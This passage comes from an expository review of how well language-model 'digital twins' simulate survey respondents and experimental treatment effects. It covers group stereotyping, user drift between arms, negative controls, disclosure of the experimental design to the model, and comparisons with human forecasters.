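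Twins can exaggerate the differences between groups and still vary too little overall, because the total variance is the variance between groups plus the average variance within them. A stereotype raises the first and lowers the second. Suppose two equally large groups rate a policy from 0 to 100, and a model triples the gap between them but halves the disagreement within each. The invented figures below show the result.

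| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 45 and 55 | 35 and 65 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 20 | 10 |
| Standard deviation overall | 20.6 | 18.0 |
| Share of variance that group membership explains | 6% | 69% |

A person's group predicts most of their opinion in the simulation but very little of it in reality. A researcher who looked only at the overall spread of opinions might miss this, because that spread is only a little low.

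Language models can also understate the differences between groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with ten American and Canadian surveys. The groups differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and the questions covered seven topics, including health, crime and politics. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On some questions about everyday experience, such as access to services, they erased the differences. They rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Shrinking every simulated gap by the same proportion would therefore make the results less accurate on topics where the models already understate the differences.

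Ratto found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey average. Suppose 60 percent of people agree with a statement, including 55 percent of one group and 65 percent of another. Answering 60 percent for both groups misses by 5 points each time. A model that answers 45 and 75 correctly identifies which group agrees more, but misses by 10 points each time. The models' errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Some researchers would particularly like to simulate these groups because they are hard to recruit.

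A benchmark called SimBench covers far more models and countries, though with an easier baseline. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries and asked 45 models to predict how the answers would divide among the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and dividing the answers equally scores 0. If people split 80 to 20 on a question, for example, an even split is 30 points off and a prediction of 60 to 40 is 20 points off, which removes a third of the error and scores about 33. (The real formula averages the even-split error over each dataset.)

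The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but the gains may be slowing. In the Qwen2.5 family of chat models, the score rose about 10 points per doubling in size between 3 billion parameters (−12.0) and 32 billion (23.8), then about 3 points per doubling up to 72 billion (27.6). Extra reasoning time did not help. All these models are now old, and newer ones may score higher.

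For 6,343 of the test cases, the models had to predict the answers of a particular group, such as people aged 30 to 49. Hu and colleagues chose questions that groups answer differently. The models did worst on groups defined by religion or ideology. Each case covers only one characteristic, because combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 left too few respondents for a reliable comparison. The score doesn't show whether a model captures anything specific to the group, since a model that always predicts the national average could still do much better than an even split. Ratto's comparison with the survey average is therefore the harder test.

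Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, is a likely reason for the near-unanimous answers. It improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where opinion is divided. It makes a model follow the prompt better, but also concentrates the model's answers on the most likely option.

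Testing simulations on familiar questions can hide these problems. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, is a survey company with an interest in the answer, but we would expect this pattern from a model trained on many polls about Trump.

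### Which errors cancel between arms

These findings concern the answers that simulated people give. An error in a group's average answer biases the estimated treatment effect for that group only if the error differs between the treatment and control arms, because an equal error in both cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. The same is true of errors in the average for a whole arm.

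Suppose half of the second clinic's patients are young and half are old, and a simulation exaggerates the difference between the two groups in the way Pew observed.

| Patients | Real, no reminder | Real, reminder | Simulated, no reminder | Simulated, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 40% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Old | 60% | 70% | 75% | 85% |

The simulation puts the age gap at 50 points when it is really 20. But each group's error is the same in both arms, so the simulated effect is correct, at 10 points for both young and old. The two groups' errors can differ, as long as each is the same with and without the reminder and both arms have the same mix of young and old.

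If the clinic compares its real treated patients with the simulated control arm, the simulation's errors don't cancel out. The reminder appears to raise attendance by 25 points among the young (50 minus 25) and lower it by 5 points among the old (70 minus 75). These average to 10, so the overall result looks fine. But a clinic that acted on the results by age would stop texting its older patients, who benefit just as much as the young.

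Too little variation within a group does not by itself change the difference between two averages. If each simulated answer moves halfway towards its own arm's average, both averages stay the same. But it does change results expressed in standard deviations, which researchers often use to compare studies with different scales. An effect of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20, but 0.2 if a simulation has halved it to 10.

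With yes-or-no outcomes, too little variation in a simulation can distort the estimated effect. Suppose each patient attends if their motivation is above a threshold. A reminder that raises everyone's motivation slightly only changes the behaviour of patients who were just below the threshold, and the number of those patients depends on how much motivation varies. The table compares the real effect of a reminder with the effect in a simulation that has the right average motivation but half the standard deviation, assuming that motivation follows a bell curve.

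| Real attendance without a reminder | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 19 points |
| 90% | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |

At the first clinic, the simulated patients are clustered near the threshold, so the reminder moves far too many of them above it. At the other, nearly all of them are already well above it, so the reminder seems useless. A model whose simulated people are too similar can therefore exaggerate an effect in one setting and miss it in another, even if every group's average is right.

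### When the mix of people changes

The third kind of group error is an error in the estimated treatment effects. Subtracting one arm from the other can't remove it, because the error is in the difference between the arms. These errors can cancel out by chance in the overall average, but reappear when someone applies the result to a different population.

Suppose a reminder raises attendance by 2 points in one group of patients and by 10 points in another group of the same size, so the average effect is 6 points. A simulation that doesn't distinguish the groups gives 6 for both. Comparing its average with that of a trial in this population would show no error, even though its estimate for each group is off by 4 points.

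Another clinic wants to use the result, and 80 percent of its patients belong to group A. The true average effect there is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points, but the simulation still gives 6 because it predicts 6 for both groups. The table adds a second simulation, which exaggerates the difference between the groups and gives −2 for group A and 14 for group B.

| Share of patients in group A | True effect | Simulation with 6 and 6 | Simulation with −2 and 14 |
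|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 6.0 | 10.8 |

Both simulations pass the test in the original population and fail in the other two, in opposite directions. The error in the average is the sum of each group's error multiplied by its share of the population. The first simulation is 4 points too high for group A and 4 points too low for group B. These errors cancel when each group is 50 percent of the population, but when group A is 80 percent, the average is 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4 points too high.

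Pollsters routinely reweight human surveys. If a poll has too few young people, they give each young person's answer more weight. This works when the young people in the sample resemble those outside it. Reweighting simulated people corrects the proportions of the groups but not errors in how the model simulates each group, so personas in the right proportions can still give the wrong average.

Errors by group also matter when the population stays the same but someone must decide whom to treat. If a reminder is worth its cost only when it raises attendance by at least 5 points, the first clinic should text only group B. If it relied on the simulation that estimates 6 points for both groups, it would text everyone. The exaggerated simulation would lead it to the right decision, even though both estimated effects are wrong.

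### Tests of effects by group

Most of the evidence on groups is about how well models reproduce answers, and only a few tests look at treatment effects. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a study of 70 survey experiments, reports the most favourable result: models predicted effects with similar accuracy for men and women, Black and white participants, and Democrats and Republicans. This is good evidence against the idea that simulated effects are accurate only for the groups that dominate the training text. It also shows that a model may do worse on a group's answers without doing much worse on its responses to a treatment, as we would expect if many errors in the answers are the same in both arms and cancel when the arms are compared.

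The study measured accuracy mainly by correlation across treatments, and a model can score well on that in every group while ignoring group membership. High correlations within groups therefore don't show that the model can predict how the groups differ. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points among Democrats and by 1, 2 and 3 points among Republicans. A simulation that predicts 3, 6 and 9 for everyone correlates perfectly with the real effects in both parties, but it misses that every message works twice as well on Democrats. Ignoring the groups does no harm if an experiment's effects are similar across them, but where the effects differ, a researcher has to compare the simulated difference between groups with the real one.

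Market research provides some of this more direct evidence. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between products whose features and prices vary at random, so the value a group places on a feature is a treatment effect for that group. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by Brand and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT could not meaningfully reflect how these values differ between demographic groups. Training the model on human choices within a product category did recover the direction and rough size of the average values. The models tested are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

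Such tests are scarce partly because they need so many people. If the two groups are the same size, the estimated difference between their effects has about twice the random error of the estimated overall effect, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many participants. In the trial with 1,225 patients per arm, the typical error would be 2 points for the average effect and about 4 for the difference between groups A and B. A trial of that size would have only about an even chance of detecting the true difference of 8 points at the usual 5 percent level.

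## Keeping the treatment and control populations the same

At the second clinic, the errors about young and old patients cancelled out because both simulated arms had the same proportion of each. A researcher can seemingly guarantee the same mix by putting the same personas in both arms.

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) counts having identical treatment and control populations among the method's biggest advantages. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the age, income, region and other details of respondents to the Bank of England's inflation survey, and asked how much prices had changed over the past year. In the treatment arm, the prompt also included recent inflation figures for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. With GPT-3.5's randomness set to zero, the figures raised the average answer from 3.2 to 10.8 percent.

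The researchers argue that they can always "observe the same subject under any treatment state", so they don't need the potential outcomes framework, which assumes that this is impossible. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) takes a similar view of research on persuasive messages, and suggests that such comparisons may even be more valid than ordinary experiments.

Anesti and colleagues name two possible sources of error in their average: an unrepresentative sample, and differences between GPT-3.5 and people. But their two prompts may also lead the model to simulate different people. Few households know that restaurant prices rose by 9.8 percent, so a prompt with that figure could lead the model to answer as someone who follows economic news. Both arms list the same traits, but traits that aren't listed can still differ between them.

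### How the treatment text changes the person

Victoria Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this objection in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a researcher compares two AI health coaches using a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. One coach asks technical questions about his training, and the other talks about physical activity in general terms. To keep each conversation coherent, the model may write as a serious athlete in the first and as someone less active in the second. The two arms would then contain different people even though the persona is word for word the same, a problem called user drift.

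Drift occurs because language models infer what people are like from context, the same ability that makes them useful. Serious athletes seek out technical coaches, so a model trained on such conversations learns that technical talk is good evidence that the person being coached is an athlete. In a real experiment, the man is or isn't an athlete before anyone assigns him a coach, but in the simulation the model fills in his fitness after the coach has been chosen.

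Lin and colleagues express the difference with two formulas. They use these symbols:

- A is the arm, here the technical or the general coach.
- L is the set of traits that the persona states, here age and sex.
- X is the person's full set of traits, including the unstated ones.
- Y is the outcome, here a rating of the coach from 0 to 100.

For a finite list of possible traits, the average outcome in one arm is

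randomised trial: Σ E[Y | A, X, L] × P(X | L)

simulation: Σ E[Y | A, X, L] × P(X | A, L)

The symbol Σ means a sum over every possible X. The first factor, E[Y | A, X, L], is the average rating people with traits X give in arm A, and it is the same in both lines. The second factor is the weight of those people in the average. In a trial, the weight is P(X | L), the share of people with traits X among everyone who fits the persona. It doesn't depend on A because people are assigned to arms at random. In the simulation, the weight is P(X | A, L), the share the model infers from both the persona and the treatment text.

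Now suppose athletes rate either coach 80 and other men rate either coach 50, so the choice of coach has no effect on anyone. The model implies that 60 percent of the men are athletes in one arm and 30 percent in the other.

| Arm | Athletes | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 60% | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 | 68 |
| General coach | 30% | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 | 59 |

The simulation shows an effect of 9 points, but the true effect is zero. The error is the difference in the share of athletes between the two arms (0.3) times the difference in ratings between athletes and non-athletes (30 points). If 45 percent of real 30-year-old men were athletes, a large trial would find an average rating of 63.5 in both arms.

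Each simulated rating in this example is exactly right for the kind of man who gives it. But the level bias is +4.5 points in one arm and −4.5 in the other, so the biases add up to a 9-point error in the difference between the arms instead of cancelling. Drift can also hide a real effect. If every man rated the technical coach 9 points lower than the general one, both simulated averages would be 59 and the coaches would look equally good.

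A lottery would also have balanced the unstated traits, but a simulation isn't guaranteed to. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* makes the same distinction, describing experiments on people as correct by design and experiments on model responses as "correct only by assumption".

### Detecting drift

A researcher can't see all of a simulated person's traits but can ask about some of them, including traits that the treatment can't change. For example, one conversation with a coach can't change a man's race or whether he ran competitively at school. If the answers to such questions differ between the treatment and control groups by more than chance would explain, the groups represent different populations. Epidemiologists call these traits negative control outcomes and use them to find hidden bias in studies without random assignment.

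A good negative control must also be related to the unstated traits that affect the outcome. For example, whether someone ran in school would reveal a drift towards athletes, while race might not.

Lin and colleagues measure the difference between the arms with the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|

Z is the answer to the negative control question, 1 and 0 stand for the two arms, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If Z is whether the man is an athlete, the distance is ½ × (|0.6 − 0.3| + |0.4 − 0.7|) = 0.3, so 30 percent of the men in one arm would have to answer differently for the two arms to match. A distance of 0 means that the arms have identical distributions of answers, and 1 means that they have no answer in common. The size of the false effect also depends on the ratings. If athletes and other men gave the same ratings, there would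 be no false effect even at a distance of 0.3.

Two copies of a persona can answer differently in the same arm, so the measured distance is usually above zero even without drift. For a trait that half the simulated users have, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 answers per arm and about 0.25 with five. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring how much answers vary within one condition before interpreting a difference between conditions.

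### Adding traits to the persona

If the arms differ on unstated traits, an obvious remedy is to state more of them. Lin and colleagues do this in rounds:

1. Show each persona the treatment in one conversation and the control in another, and repeat this many times.
2. In separate branches of each conversation, ask for the outcome, the negative controls and some further traits, such as religion. The branches keep one answer from influencing the next.
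3. Calculate the distance for each persona and average it. Stop if the average is below a threshold.
4. Otherwise, pick one of the answers about further traits at random for each persona, drawing equally from both arms. Add it to the persona and start again with fresh conversations.

In the coaching example, the fourth step makes each persona an athlete with a probability of 45 percent, halfway between 60 and 30. Each persona is the same in both arms, so the average rating is 63.5 in each and the false effect disappears.

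Adjustment makes the two arms comparable, but they may still not be representative, because the 45 percent comes from the model and may not match the true share of athletes. This matters if the treatment works better for some people than for others. Say athletes rate the technical coach 90 and all other ratings stay as they were. Without adjustment, the simulated averages are 74 and 59, a difference of 15 points. Fixing the share of athletes at 45 percent in both arms reduces the estimate to 4.5 points, which is correct for a population with that share. If only 10 percent of real 30-year-old men are serious athletes, the true average effect is 1 point.

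The procedure adds only a few traits at a time because long personas are expensive and can make a model's answers worse. Each fixed trait may also narrow the simulated population.

### Drift in a survey and in recommendations

Lin and colleagues tested the procedure on six models, starting from personas that gave only age and sex. For most models they used 100 personas and ran each one 30 times in both arms. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash they used 10 personas and five runs, so its measured drift is much noisier.

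In the survey experiment, simulated Americans said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the federal government. Before answering, one group read that many people want more border security because of national security and the rule of law. The other group read that immigrants contribute to the economy and fill essential jobs. The negative controls were citizenship, race, party, ideology and the priority of five other issues.

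In the other two experiments, a simulated user asked an AI recommender for a book or a film. The researchers told the recommender to discuss a particular title positively in one arm and negatively in the other. After several exchanges, the user rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read or watch it.

| Experiment | Drift at the start | Drift as traits were added |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Substantial, and largest in Gemma-3-4B | Fell overall, after rising at first in several models |
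| Books | Varied widely between models | Fell clearly in Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Films | Very little in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B | Fell clearly in Gemma-4-31B and both versions of Qwen3 |

The drift in the survey rose early on, when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, the kinds of facts that most personas contain. Adding such facts can increase the drift because a new fact may make the treatment text more informative about the traits still missing. Studies without random assignment have a similar problem, since adjusting for some confounders but not others can increase bias. The drift then fell when the researchers added religion and religious attendance. It fell further when they added questions chosen for this experiment, such as how often the person worried about crime and whether they worked in an industry that employs many immigrants.

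Adjustment mostly failed with GPT-OSS-20B in the book and film experiments, where drift stayed flat or barely changed. This model often refused to answer the negative control questions in some settings, which can hide drift. It was also one of the two worst models at repeating the facts in its persona after a conversation about books, and a stated trait can't keep a simulated person the same if the model loses track of it. But forgetting doesn't fully explain the failure, because Gemma-3-4B was the worst at repeating those facts and adjustment still reduced its drift in the book experiment.

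These results also depend on the choice of negative controls. Some of the survey controls are questionable because a statement about national security could change a real person's view of how urgent it is to deal with terrorism, so part of the measured drift may be a real effect of the statement. In the book experiment, the demographic controls hardly differed between arms for some models even though the estimated effect kept changing, so some drift probably went undetected.

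The estimated effects generally changed during the first rounds and then settled, as we would expect if drift had distorted the original estimates. But an estimate can settle on the wrong number, and Lin and colleagues had no human results for these treatments to compare with. Gemini 3 Flash's survey effect began close to zero and settled at zero, perhaps because Google trains the model to stay neutral on sensitive topics. Adjusting for drift would not remove the effect of such training.

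### A price can change the whole shop

Models fill in a person's surroundings as well as their traits. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, since extended), Gui and Toubia simulated shoppers deciding whether to buy 40 common products, such as Coca-Cola and batteries. They set each product's price at 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times at each level, changing nothing else in the prompt.

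They also asked the model to fill in some facts that a new price tag can't affect. When the price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product, and more days until the product expired. These differences are drift, because the experiment was meant to change only one price. The same correlations make sense in real shops, where food close to its expiry date is often cheaper and expensive shops charge more for everything. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point that if missing context enters the two arms differently, the comparison between them changes.

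Gui and Toubia also ran the experiment with about 1,000 Americans. Their purchases fell as the price rose, whereas GPT-4o-mini's first rose and then fell, even excluding the price of zero. Drift could explain the rise, since a very low price may suggest that the product is about to expire.

Giving the simulated shoppers demographic traits improved the demand curve but didn't fix it. For Coca-Cola, the prompt also stated that a competing product cost $8.26. The simulated shoppers then always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it. Real shoppers often don't check the competing price, but the prompt drew the simulated shoppers' attention to it. Psychologists call this tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question draws attention to "focalism".

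Analysts of human data don't face this trade-off, because they adjust for a variable after people have decided. In a simulation, the variable goes into the prompt and can change the decision. Gui and Toubia tested how much this matters by adding traits one after another to personas from the Twin-2K-500 panel, whose members had answered the same pricing questions.

| Traits in the persona | Average error in the share who buy |
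|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 22.5 points |
| The same, plus how easily the person spends money | 9.7 points |
| The same, plus two measures of impatience | 9.9 points |
| The same, plus aversion to risk | 14.1 points |
| All 30 traits | 19.3 points |

Adding one relevant trait to the persona cut the error by more than half, but adding the next 15 doubled it. The traits were always added in the same order, so we can't tell whether particular traits increased the error or the persona became too long. These are also errors in level, which can shrink even if the estimated effect of price gets no more accurate.

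### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. "This product costs $8. Do you buy it?" can be about people who happen to find the product at $8, or about what people would do if someone set the price to $8. In Pearl's notation, the answers are P(Y | price) and P(Y | do(price)). If they differ, a model that gives one answer to the prompt must get one of the two questions wrong, however capable it is. This follows from logic, but it doesn't show which question a given model will answer.

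Extra detail can make the ambiguity worse. A prompt might mention a soda's price, its sugar content and a health article the shopper just read, without indicating which of the three the researcher varied.

Their remedy, which they call unblinding, is to describe the experiment in the prompt. They tell the model that the survey draws the price at random from a given range, and that each customer sees one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. Unblinding reduced the average error in every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. The table gives the errors for GPT-4o-mini, including versions that they trained further on human data and tested on product types left out of the survey training data.

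| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Design hidden | Design revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.2 points | 39.7 points |
| Trained on survey answers | 13.4 points | 11.3 points |
| Trained on survey answers and Amazon purchases | 23.3 points | 12.0 points |

Revealing the design helps, but the original model's forecasts are still poor. A forecast that 50 percent of people would buy each product at each price can't be off by more than 50 points, so its error would have been smaller than the first one in the table. Training on human answers helped much more than revealing the design. The Amazon records include only purchases, and adding them to the training data made the forecasts much less accurate when the design was hidden. When the design was revealed, the model could tell the survey apart from the shopping records, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared.

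A weakness of the comparison is that the two prompts differ in more than the description of the design. The model plays a customer in the blinded prompt and an expert in predicting customer behavior in the unblinded one. GPT-4 also did better as an observer than as a participant in the field experiments that Chen and colleagues simulated, so some of the improvement may come from the change of role. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to test the expert role without the description of the design.

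### The risk of revealing too much

Experimenters usually hide the design from human participants, who might otherwise behave as they think the researcher wants. This risk may be smaller than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who found that telling people the hypothesis did not change treatment effects in a test with over 12,000 participants.

Some language models are far more suggestible. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran classic psychology experiments on models with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. One was Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of lines after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. Another tested framing, the tendency to prefer a safe option more when choosing between gains than between losses. A third tested the sunk cost effect, the tendency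 to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the textbook versions of the tasks.

| Effect | Experiment not named | Experiment named | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | about 37% |
| Framing | 2 points | 62 points | about 50 points |
| Sunk cost | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

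Naming the experiment in the prompt created two effects that were otherwise absent, and made conformity more than twice as common as it is in people. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it typically stated the correct answer and then followed the group. Two Llama models, however, hardly conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Naming it also had little effect on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an arbitrary number.

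Gui and Toubia's prompt is milder because it describes how the price varies without naming an expected result. But any model trained on text about economics can predict that demand should fall as the price rises, and could produce a sensible curve from that alone. This does little harm when the theory is correct. It would be a serious problem for a clinic, though, if the model predicted that an ineffective new reminder would work because reminders usually do.

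Leaving the design out of the prompt may not hide it from the model. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues, contrary to Gui and Toubia, that simulated participants should not know the hypothesis or the design. In its audit of 576 published simulations of social behaviour, six recent models correctly identified a simulation's purpose from its instructions 65.2 percent of the time. Older models did so 50.8 percent of the time in a pilot review of 39 papers, though the choice of papers may explain part of the difference. A model that can identify an experiment's purpose when asked doesn't necessarily answer differently because of it.

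A reasonable compromise is to tell the model how people were assigned their treatment but not what the researcher expects. The clinic's prompt could state in both arms that a lottery decided who received a text. Whether a patient received a text then implies nothing else about them, so the model can avoid drift. The clinic could then test the prompt on a reminder that made no difference in a real trial, to see whether the simulation produces a false effect.

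### Showing both arms to the same simulated person

Researchers can give every persona both treatments, as Anesti and colleagues did, or use different personas in each arm, in which case one arm may contain more athletes by chance. If 45 percent of personas are athletes and each arm has 100 personas, the share of athletes typically differs between arms by about 7 percentage points, which shifts the estimated effect of the coach by about 2 points. Using the same personas in both arms removes this imbalance. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, cut their standard errors by a factor of about 2.4 by doing this, although the simulated effects were still too large.

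But pairing only matches the traits that the persona states. If the persona doesn't mention sport, the simulated population is still implicitly 60 percent athletes in one conversation and 30 percent in the other. More runs bring the estimate closer to the false effect of 9 points, and pairing only reduces the number of runs this takes.

The researcher could instead show both versions in a single conversation. The model then has to infer one person from both texts, so that person is less likely to change between versions, but the answers are no longer independent. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) warns that showing options together introduces anchoring and a bias towards options in certain positions. Showing both versions also makes it obvious what the researcher is varying, so it carries the same risks as describing the design.

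Even without drift, the difference between a persona's two answers only estimates the average effect among people who fit the description. Kutzner and colleagues suggest checking this estimate against a human experiment on people with the same profiles, comparing both the average effect and how the groups rank by effect.

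## How closely simulated effects match measured effects

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, 2026) reports the largest comparison of simulated effects with those measured in human experiments. It provides the best evidence so far that simulated people can respond to a treatment roughly as real people do.

### Seventy survey experiments

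The original researchers preregistered all 70 survey experiments in the main archive and ran them on nationally representative samples of Americans. Preregistration makes the archive a better benchmark, because researchers who can choose afterwards which results to report tend to pick the impressive ones.

In each condition, GPT-4 received the message, the survey question and a set of personas representative of Americans, and estimated how each person would answer.

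The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones. Miller reported a correlation of 0.85 in 2025, which means that a straight line fitted to the predictions accounts for about 72 percent of the variation in measured effects. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, the 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The working paper had 476 effects and 105,165 participants, compared with 469 and 119,330 in the published archive, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to the archive.

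Other results in the published study strengthen the case. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also achieved high correlations, so the finding doesn't depend on one company's product. GPT-4 did well on studies that weren't yet public when its training data ended. It was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human forecasters, and combining its predictions with theirs was more accurate than using either alone. This could be because people and GPT-4 make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel when their predictions are combined.

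However, GPT-4's effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. User drift could be one reason. Another could be that real participants skim the message, while a model processes every word. Bickley also mentions some differences in accuracy between groups, with higher accuracy for white and Republican participants.

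### Many treatments against one control group

Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many treatments against one control group. The correlations were lower in this archive, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

Ranking the treatments in a megastudy is harder because they resemble each other. Across 70 unrelated experiments, a model can score well by predicting broad differences, such as that opinions on an obscure regulation shift more easily than opinions on abortion. Predicting such differences doesn't help to rank 20 appointment reminders that differ only in wording.

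The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each simulated effect is the true effect plus a random error, and each measured effect is the true effect plus sampling noise. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true effects, then

correlation = T² / √((T² + S²) × (T² + M²))

where T is the standard deviation of the true effects, S that of the simulation's errors and M that of the sampling noise. The table uses invented values, in percentage points, and the simulation is equally accurate in both columns.

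| | Unrelated experiments | One megastudy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the true effects (T) | 5 | 1.5 |
| Simulation error (S) | 3 | 3 |
| Sampling noise (M) | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of simulated and measured effects | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Correlation for a perfect simulation (S = 0) | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The correlation falls from 0.84 to 0.37 even though the model is no worse at predicting any single effect. A low correlation in a megastudy therefore doesn't prove that the simulation is bad, and a model with a high correlation across assorted experiments may still be unable to choose between similar messages. A megastudy is easier in one respect. All its treatments share a control arm, so if the simulated control arm's average outcome is too high or too low, every effect shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

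The study in which GPT-4's forecasts reached a correlation of 0.89 is a real example. Its 24 effects concern how people judge a man or woman who gets angry at work. Participants rated the person on six characteristics, such as warmth and dominance, and the researchers calculated an effect on each characteristic for every combination of the person's gender and the participant's. Gender made surprisingly little difference, so Lippert and colleagues point out that the high correlation comes largely from differences between the six characteristics. GPT-4 could achieve it mainly by predicting how anger affects each characteristic, even if it predicted differences between men and women poorly.

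Language models also have trouble reproducing interactions, which are differences between two effects, such as the extra benefit of a reminder for people who live far from the clinic. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) likewise concludes that simulated participants can recover the existence and direction of an effect, but not necessarily its size or how much it varies across groups.

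### The human forecasters

Saying that a model is as accurate as human forecasters means little unless we know who the forecasters were and how many there were. The average of many people's forecasts, called a pooled forecast, is usually much better than a typical member's forecast. Lippert and colleagues collected forecasts of their 24 effects from 119 researchers, two groups of students at the University of Auckland, and repeated runs of two models. The students' figures here are from before the students received any help.

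| Forecaster | Average correlation, single forecast | Correlation, pooled forecast | Squared error, pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Students, group 1 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Students, group 2 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A single GPT-4 forecast was better than a typical researcher's, but the advantage almost disappeared after pooling. The ranking of forecasters also depends heavily on the measure used. One group of students had the highest correlation in the table, but their squared error was more than four times GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's forecasts were nearly unrelated to the results, yet had a smaller squared error than those of either student group.

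The first group of students then consulted a GPT-4 chatbot and revised their forecasts, which raised their average correlation from 0.43 to 0.48. The second group searched the internet, and their average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.37. The difference between these improvements was not statistically significant.

### Whether the model remembered the results

A model trained on a paper can appear to predict its findings by repeating them, which wouldn't help with a new treatment. To test for this, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that nobody had published or publicly posted by the cutoff date for GPT-4's training data. In the 2024 working paper, the correlation between simulated and measured effects was 0.90 for these studies, compared with 0.85 overall. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicts unpublished studies better, because a correlation also depends on how much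 the true effects vary.

The test rules out the possibility that the model is simply reproducing a result from a paper in its training data, but the result could have leaked in other ways. Researchers present findings at seminars and mention them on their websites long before they post a paper. Whoever writes the prompt may also know the result and unintentionally word the prompt to favour it. Lippert and colleagues knew the 24 effects before they were published, and tried to limit this risk by committing to a single prompt.

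GPT-4's training data may also have included reports of many similar experiments. I don't think this makes the test unfair, because human experts also draw on past experiments when they forecast. But accurate predictions for new experiments on familiar topics don't show that a model can predict the effect of a treatment unlike any that researchers have tried.

Models sometimes recall published results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to report any results they remembered. They remembered none from the papers in her final sample but recognised some from papers she had already excluded because the findings had been public earlier.

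Another approach is to compare how the effect varies between people, as well as its average. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) uses an experiment in which Americans learned that 79 percent of the population think people should try to fight global warming. Someone who had guessed 40 percent has more to learn from this figure than someone who had guessed 75. The study therefore checks whether the simulated effect depends on the earlier guess in the same way as it does among real respondents. A model that had only memorised the average effect could easily get this pattern wrong. The study also tests the models separately for knowledge of the published result.

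Checks like these get harder as models improve. Hewitt told Miller that newer models have more recent studies in their training data and can search the web, so researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online.

### Predicting field experiments

Survey experiments measure what people say after reading something, which is close to what a language model does, while field experiments measure behaviour, such as whether people find a job or donate money. The broadest test on such behaviour is *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, in which Chen, Hu and Lu used 276 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024.

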